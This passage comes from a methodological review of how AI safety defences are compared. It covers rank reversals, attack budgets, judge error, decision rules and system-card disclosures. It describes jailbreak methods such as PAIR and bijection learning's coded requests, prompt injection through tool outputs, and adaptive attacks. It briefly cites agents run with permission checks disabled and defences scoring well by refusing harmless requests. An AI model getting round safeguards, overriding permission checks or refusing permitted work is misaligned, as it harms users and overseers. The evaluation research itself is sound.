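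The test also assumes that the differences come from independent samples. A tester who uses the same prompts under both conditions breaks that assumption and would need the version that Bayman and colleagues mention for two correlated estimates.

### Sorting the reported cases

The test separates some reversals in published defence results that look alike. Erase-and-Check beat Self-Denoised Smoothing by 16 points on Phi-4 and lost by 15 on Granite, with 100 prompts each. That gives $Q \approx 5.0$, well above 2.71. But this was the clearest of six pairs, and correcting for six tries raises the p-value to about 0.07. $Q$ is only about 2.0 for MELON and Model Armor, which swapped places on Llama when the attacker switched from a template to a search. It is about 1.0 for WildGuard and Semantic Smoothing, where one test showed the harmful request and the other hid it. These calculations use only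 the published rates, so they can't pair results from shared prompts.

In the next table, "clear" means that noise is unlikely to explain the gap in either direction, and "possible" means that noise could explain at least one of the gaps.

| What researchers compared | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard | Type of jailbreak | Clear reversal |
| Filters on prompts and filters on answers | Type of jailbreak | Clear reversal |
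| Data-free distillation and SELENA | Ordinary images or planted canaries | Clear reversal |
| GradDiff and SimNPO | Privacy counted or left out | Clear reversal |
| RULE-GradDiff and NPO | Least leakage or closest to a retrained model | Clear reversal |
| Erase-and-Check and Self-Denoised Smoothing | Model they protect | Possible reversal |
| MELON and Model Armor | Template or search attack | Possible reversal |
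| WildGuard and Semantic Smoothing | Original request shown or hidden | Possible reversal |
| LoUK and BLUR-NPO | 1 or 128 answers | Possible reversal |
| Refusal-gated decoding and TPC | Temperature 1 or 2 | Possible reversal |
| Repeating the user's request and no defence | Attack in tool output or tool description | Possible reversal |
| Latent adversarial training and ordinary Llama 3.1 | Default or top-k decoding | Level shift only |
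| MetaSecAlign and ordinary Llama 3.3 | Template or adaptive attack | Level shift only |
| SCRUB, SPARSITY and other unlearning methods | Common or per-record privacy attack | Mostly level shift |
| Three ways of training an image classifier | Average or low-false-positive metric | Level shift only |

Some rank reversals between models are also clear. In the two-surface study, for example, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash switched order by wide margins when the same hostile text moved from a tool's output to its description.

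All the clear reversals between interventions come from changing the kind of attack, the set of records or the definition of success. Changing the decoding or the number of answers has produced only possible reversals.

### Are reversals common, or do researchers go looking for them?

A list of cases can't show how common reversals are, because people remember and publish the striking ones. Complete counts are better evidence. In each of these comparisons, the published results cover every pair of interventions:

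| What changed between the tests | Pairs that reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 answer or 128, for unlearning methods | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Temperature 1 or 2, for methods that preserve refusals | 12 of 210 (6%) |
| User's question left in or deleted from poisoned documents | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Template or search attack on agents | 18 of 63 (29%) |
| Ordinary images or planted canaries | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Privacy counted or left out, for unlearning methods | 19 of 28 (68%) |
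| Least leakage or closest to a retrained model | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The last three rates are above the 50% expected for unrelated rankings, but they don't show that safety rankings rarely hold when the test changes, because the researchers still chose which conditions to compare. Aerni and colleagues picked canaries that would expose each privacy defence's weakness. This is a good way to find leaks, but those canaries aren't a sample of ordinary tests. Counts like these also include reversals between near-ties, including at least three of the nine privacy reversals and all 12 in the temperature comparison.

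Testing under many conditions makes it easy to find a reversal by chance. Suppose again that A is truly 5 points safer than B everywhere, and a researcher tests them under ten conditions with 50 fresh prompts each. The measured order will differ between at least two of the conditions about 97% of the time. A paper that presented the most dramatic pair as its main result would be reporting noise. *SafetyRepro* reduced this risk by fixing its settings in advance, but it chose which results to highlight afterwards.

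Selection may hide reversals in the published record as well as exaggerate them. A team that introduces a defence has a reason to show that it ranks first everywhere, and can choose conditions and rivals that favour it. Several of the reports of a stable order come from such teams.

Beyer and colleagues themselves give some reasons to trust rankings more than scores. A large difference can show up even with 50 prompts, and they cite evidence that improvements to image classifiers often carry over to new datasets. Peto's view that reversals are rare in medicine is less reassuring, because many medical trials compare a treatment with a placebo or usual care, so a reversal requires the treatment to do harm. Two defences that work in different ways can change places without either doing harm. The closest equivalent to those trials in AI safety is comparing a defence with no defence, and none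 of the 12 reversals in the temperature comparison involved the undefended option.

Searching for reversals would have raised the counts for temperature and number of answers, so it probably doesn't explain why those counts are low. The high counts for new attacks, records and goals probably overstate how often an ordinary change of test would reverse a ranking. None of these studies drew its interventions and conditions from a representative list of the tests developers use, so they can't provide a single reversal rate for safety comparisons in general.

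## What must a safety comparison state, and how should one choose when tests disagree?

A safety comparison should state who attacked, what they wanted, how many attempts they had, how the model generated its answers, how the tester judged those answers, and how much each intervention reduced the model's usefulness. If one intervention is at least as safe as its rivals under every condition that matters, and safer under at least one, it dominates them and the choice is easy. Otherwise the developer has to decide how much weight to give each condition, and sensible weighting rules can lead to different choices from the same scores.

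### What a score estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues liken attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. They argue that safety researchers often publish similarly mismatched comparisons without noticing.

To make clear what a score estimates, they define a threat model with three parts:

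- The success criterion, $s$, is the correct verdict on whether an answer counts as harmful. For a company's usage policy, this could be an expert's ruling.
- The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, says which harmful requests attackers make and how often.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and limits, such as whether the attacker can practise on the system itself or only on a similar one.

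For an attacker with $k$ attempts per goal, the quantity of interest is then

$$\alpha_k = P_{q\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(q, y_t)=1 \text{ for some } t\le k\,\big]$$

where $q$ is a goal and $y_t$ is the system's $t$-th answer under those conditions. The tester can't observe $\alpha_k$ directly, so a finite list of prompts takes the place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge takes the place of $s$.

A comparison is sound if its estimands are comparable and its measurement is valid. For the estimands to be comparable, A's $\alpha_k$ and B's must use the same criterion, goals, budget and conditions. The measurement is valid if the prompts and the judge are good enough substitutes for the real goals and criterion. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't make the estimands more comparable or the measurement more valid.

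Chouldechova and colleagues found a validity problem in the prompts that Chu and colleagues used to compare 17 jailbreaks. One of the 160 "harmful" prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering the other two clearly would not. An intervention that refused all ten would get a perfect safety score in this category, partly for refusing harmless questions.

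Disputes about the success criterion also arise outside research. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher shared what looked like jailbroken answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some came from another source and the rest contained only general, public information. The rest could count as a successful jailbreak if any answer to a forbidden request is enough, but not if the answer must give real help towards causing harm.

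### Writing the conditions into the claim

A conditioned claim can follow this form:

> Against [attacker], who knew [what] and had [k] attempts per goal, A failed on [x]% of [goals] and B failed on [y]%. The model decoded at [settings] with [safeguards] active, and [judge] decided what counted as a failure. A completed [u]% of ordinary tasks and B completed [v]%.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI also gives refusal rates for both models on its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests. With those rates filled in, the claim becomes:

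> On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The attacker was [static or adaptive], knew [what] and had [k] attempts per request. The models ran with [decoding settings] and [safeguards] active, and [judge] classified responses as refusals or non-refusals. Astra answered [u]% of legitimate security questions and Sol answered [v]%.

This version is narrower because it covers only cybersecurity, and its blanks affect how the models compare. If the two rates come from single attempts and every answer that isn't a refusal is harmful, Astra fails on 8.5% of attempts and Sol on 41%. With ten independent attempts per request, Astra would fail at least once on 8.5% of requests if the same requests failed every time, and on 59% if every request were equally likely to fail. For Sol, the range is 41% to 99.5%. These ranges overlap, so Astra's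 32.5-point lead on single attempts might not hold at ten. A reversal would require Astra's failures to be spread across many requests while Sol's were concentrated on the same ones.

### Curves instead of single points

The simplest way to avoid setting an arbitrary attempt budget is to plot the attack success rate against the number of attempts, which takes only one batch of answers per goal. Readers can then see whether the curves for two interventions cross and choose the budget that fits their own users.

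A curve for one attack doesn't show what a different attack would do. The clear reversals between defences came from new types of attack, not from extra answers, so a tester who can add only one thing to a single-attempt test would probably learn more from a second type of attack than from a longer curve.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures for attacks that come in many variants. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best variant's success rate with the average over all variants:

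$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of prompts that at least one variant breaks.

They tested PAIR with three sets of instructions for the attacking model and up to three rounds of revision. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code, in 36 variants. Each test used 100 harmful prompts:

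| Attack and target | Best variant | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |

Within each attack, the models rank in the same order whether they are scored by best variant, mean or union coverage, so the new measures change the scores but not the ranking. Mistral and Qwen3 swap places between the two attacks. Mistral's six-point lead under PAIR could be noise, and Qwen3's 29-point lead under bijection learning may only mean that Qwen3 is too small to learn the code.

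The best and mean success rates both depend on which variants the tester includes. Bijection learning did best against Mistral with a setting that, by the paper's definition, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the attacker was sending the request in plain text after some examples. Without the six variants that use this setting, the best success rate falls from 81% to 28% and the mean from 15.9% to 6%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for coded requests.

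Union coverage also mixes variety with persistence, because an attacker who tries 36 variants has made 36 attempts. To separate the two, a tester could draw 36 answers from the best variant and see how much of the gap remains. To compare defences, the tester would have to use the same list of variants against each one.

### Separate checks of the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend correcting for the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, which takes a lot of hand-labelling. Suppose a judge wrongly flags about 5% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones. If people label 200 harmless answers from each intervention, each false positive rate is uncertain by about ±3 points. After correction, this adds about ±4.5 points of uncertainty to the difference between two interventions with low failure rates. A real gap of four points would stay unresolved however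 many prompts the judge scored. Labelling 800 harmless answers from each intervention would halve this added uncertainty.

### Equal effort and matched usefulness

Testers should give every defence the same attack program and resources, and publish a curve of attack success against the number of queries. If the curve is still rising when the attacker stops, the final score overstates how well the defence works.

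Usefulness needs the same care. In this invented example, B has a threshold that its developer can adjust:

| | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% |
| B, usual threshold | 12% | 92% |
| B, stricter threshold | 3% | 80% |

A looks safer than B at the usual threshold, but only because it refuses more. When both complete 80% of ordinary tasks, B is safer. The tester still has to choose the completion rate at which to compare them, and the order may be different at 92%. A better report would show attack success over a range of completion rates. For refusal training, that means training several versions of the model.

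The comparison also depends on which ordinary tasks are tested. A bakery would hardly notice a filter that blocks most questions about computer security, but a security company couldn't use it.

### Disclosure cards

A disclosure card is a short form that records a test's settings next to its score. *SafetyRepro* offers one called GRID as a starting point for researchers, and warns that whoever chooses the settings can game it. For example, a developer could try 48 settings, publish the best one, and still fill in the card honestly.

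The card also has to cover every setting that affects the ranking. On TruthfulQA, naming only the scoring method would be enough to determine the order of the three models if the test compared answer probabilities. But if the test used written answers, the model that won less often in a pair could still win in up to 36.1% of the settings.

Publishing the verdict on every answer would be more useful than a card alone. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the flaws they describe are often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed records, so they had to run new experiments. With a full record, readers could compare two interventions prompt by prompt, compute results for other budgets, or reweight the goals to match their own users.

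### A ranking that covers every attack size

Image classifiers are a clear case because the size of an attack can be measured by how much it changes the picture. The standard leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks defences by the share of images they still classify correctly under attacks of one fixed size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, evaluated 30 defended classifiers at many sizes. Under one common measure of size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking as the size varied.

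Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) uses the whole curve. For each image, a set of attacks searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Let $\rho_f(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images for which defence $f$ withstands every change up to size $\varepsilon$. The defence frontier, $\rho^*$, is the curve for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real defence in the pool. The index is the ratio of the areas under the two curves:

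$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the size at which even the frontier reaches zero. The area under a defence's curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change, so three invented images are enough to show how the index works:

| Smallest successful change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | DOI |
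|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Defence Q | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 0.75 |
| *Frontier* | *4* | *4* | *12* | *6.67* | *1* |

Q has the higher index because of one very robust image. But against an attacker limited to changes of size 3, P protects all three images and Q protects one. The index gives every size equal weight instead of choosing one size, but equal weighting is also a choice. Scionis and colleagues advise developers to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their use.

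The index also depends on the pool. If someone adds a defence that takes a change of 6 to break on every image, the frontier's average rises to 8, and the scores of P and Q fall to 0.50 and 0.625. Their order stays the same because both scores have the same denominator. But if someone adds an attack that breaks Q's third image with a change of 5, Q's average drops to 2.67 and P moves ahead. A DOI therefore can't be compared with one from another pool, and the order is only as reliable as the attacks. Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that follow the model's gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could look better than it is.

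A ranking that combines all sizes of change to an image can still depend on how size is measured. One CIFAR-10 defence ranked first when size meant the largest change to any single value in the image, but 13th when it meant the number of pixels changed.

Nobody has an equally natural scale for jailbreaks. A tester who built a similar index from attempt budgets would have to decide whether going from 1 to 10 attempts counts as much as going from 10 to 100.

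### Three rules and three winners

Suppose a developer has three interventions with these failure rates on harmful goals:

| | Ordinary use | Many attempts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| B | 5% | 12% | 45% |
| C | 12% | 14% | 40% |

None dominates another. A is safest in ordinary use and with many attempts, and C is safest against adaptive attack. Three common rules give three different choices:

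| | Weighted average | Largest regret | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.5%** | 30 points | 70% |
| B | 6.0% | **5 points** | 45% |
| C | 12.5% | 11 points | **40%** |

The weighted average assumes that 90% of harmful requests come from ordinary use, 9% from people who make many attempts and 1% from adaptive attackers. For A this gives 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 70% = 2.5%.

Regret is how much worse an intervention does than the best one available under the same condition. Under adaptive attack, A's failure rate is 70% and C's, the lowest, is 40%, so A's regret is 30 points. B has the smallest maximum regret because it is never more than 5 points worse than the best. The last rule, minimising the worst case, means choosing the intervention whose highest failure rate is lowest, which is C.

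**The weighted average** suits a developer who knows the mix of users and wants to minimise total failures. It assumes that the choice of intervention won't change the mix, but if attackers learn that A fails 70% of the time, more may come. If the other two conditions stay in the same proportion to each other, B overtakes A once adaptive attackers make up about 13% of harmful requests, and C overtakes B at about 57%.

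The weights should reflect harm as well as frequency. An adaptive attacker who works for weeks may want something far more dangerous than a casual user does. At the original mix, B becomes the better choice if each adaptive success does more than about 15 times as much harm as any other failure. C becomes the best choice only if that ratio exceeds about 130.

**Minimax regret** suits a developer who can't estimate the weights and wants to avoid a choice that looks bad in hindsight. It treats a one-point difference as equally important under every condition, and its choice depends on which options are on the list. If we add an intervention D with failure rates of 30%, 30% and 15%, the best rate under adaptive attack becomes 15%, and the largest regrets become 55 for A, 30 for B, 25 for C and 29 for D. The rule then picks C instead of B, even though it doesn't pick D. Decision analysts study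 this kind of rank reversal.

**Minimising the worst case** suits a deployment in which a determined attacker is certain to come and one success would be a disaster. The rule ignores results under all other conditions. It selects C, which does five points better than B against adaptive attack but seven points worse in ordinary use, and it would still select C if C failed on 39% of goals in ordinary use.

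A developer can also set a ceiling on the worst rate and then choose the remaining intervention with the lowest weighted average. A ceiling of 50% rules out A, and the developer chooses B. A ceiling of 10%, which may still be too high for help with biological weapons, rules out all three, so the developer shouldn't deploy any of them for that purpose.

A developer does not always have to pick one intervention for everybody. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly than others. If a developer could recognise every adaptive attacker, it could use C for them and A for everyone else, lowering the weighted average to 2.2%. In practice, some attackers will look like ordinary users or open new accounts.

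### What system cards disclose

When developers release a model, they describe its safety tests in a document called a system card, which often relies on comparisons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

Anthropic's prompt injection tests come closest to stating all the conditions a safety claim depends on. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on a benchmark covering 14 models succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. The summary also gives 0.1% for one attempt, so the single-attempt rate is uncertain. For agents that use a web browser, the card reports results with and without safeguards.

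For Fable 5, Anthropic tested coding agents against adaptive attackers who had 200 attempts per scenario. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) lists attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Readers need to know whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios. If they are shares of attempts and all scenarios are equally weak, an attacker would break 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts for Fable 5 and 98.5% for Opus 4.8.

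A developer's own summary can contain a change of rank. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. It got the best result yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. So one of the two older models beat Mythos 5 on the first tests but not on Gray Swan's. Anthropic's overall description, "broadly comparable", is fair, but a customer can't use it to determine which model is safer for coding.

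OpenAI has addressed some of the same problems. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and a warning that seeing no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. In its material on GPT-5.2, OpenAI explains that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. This is fairer than copying old scores, but readers shouldn't combine figures from two cards.

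Active safeguards are harder to specify. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. It also treats risky accounts differently, so a tester whose account OpenAI has flagged may face a stricter system than a new customer. A comparison should therefore state what kind of account the tester used.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections for training, runtime safeguards, static evaluations and external testing. This separation helps because a static test of the model and an outside attack on the whole system estimate different things. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that continually attacks Gemini with indirect prompt injections. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* points out that Google spread its safety claims for Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. A reader may have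 to consult all three to reconstruct the conditions behind one score.

### Does a full grid cost too much?

Testing every combination of settings can take many runs. *SafetyRepro* needed 1,764 runs to produce its 612 scores. A tester could instead start from one baseline and change one setting at a time, which would take 9 combinations per benchmark instead of 48. But this would miss effects that appear only when several settings change together. In *SafetyRepro*'s tests with written answers, interactions accounted for 41–54% of the variation in scores.

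A better way to save money is to test only the conditions that could change the decision. A company that serves its model at one temperature doesn't need to test others, but it does need to test more than one type of attack.

Testers can also reject a weak candidate early, because more searching can only make a defence look weaker. Scionis and colleagues suggest first running an attack that uses few queries on a new candidate. If the candidate's curve is already below the established defence's curve from the full attack, the candidate is worse. In one of their comparisons, this took 4,000 queries instead of 12,000. Similarly, if a candidate fails on clearly more jailbreak goals after 10 attempts than the current defence does after 100, it will also be worse at 100.

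Maple and colleagues argue that their measures require little extra testing because anyone who reports the best variant of an attack has already run the others. That is true for a team's own attack. But a team that compares it with five rival attacks would also have to run every variant of those, and the bijection test alone took 3,600 answers per model.

### Does a fixed protocol invite tuning?

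If developers can see the whole test, they will train on its prompts or adjust their filters to its judge, and the ranking will gradually measure how well they have adapted to the test. Leaving the test conditions unspecified is no better, because each team can then choose the ones that favour its own work.

Testers can announce the budgets, success criterion, usefulness level and decision rule in advance, but keep the prompts and some of the attacks secret and replace them regularly. This process is easier to trust when outside testers run it. OpenAI's note about which tests it built after training serves a similar purpose, since a model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist yet.

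Some evidence suggests that a fixed attack procedure can work on defences that were not used to develop it. Scionis and colleagues used 17 defences to decide how to divide queries among their attacks, then tested that division on 13 others. It came almost as close to the strongest attack available as it had on the first 17, with a gap of less than 0.4 percentage points. But nobody had built any of the 13 defences to beat that procedure, as developers might if it became the standard.

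### Do worst-case tests exaggerate ordinary risk?

A developer exaggerates by reporting a 70% failure rate under adaptive attack as if 70% of all harmful requests would succeed. Monitoring real use gives better evidence of ordinary risk. In its material on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that incidents such as running helper agents with permission checks disabled occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But monitoring counts only the incidents it detects, and a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 incidents per million completions.

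Rare attackers can also account for a large share of the harm. In the example with three interventions, adaptive attackers make only 1% of the harmful requests but cause 28% of A's failures (0.7 of the 2.5 percentage points in its average failure rate). A developer who tested only ordinary use would estimate A's failure rate at 1% instead of 2.5%.
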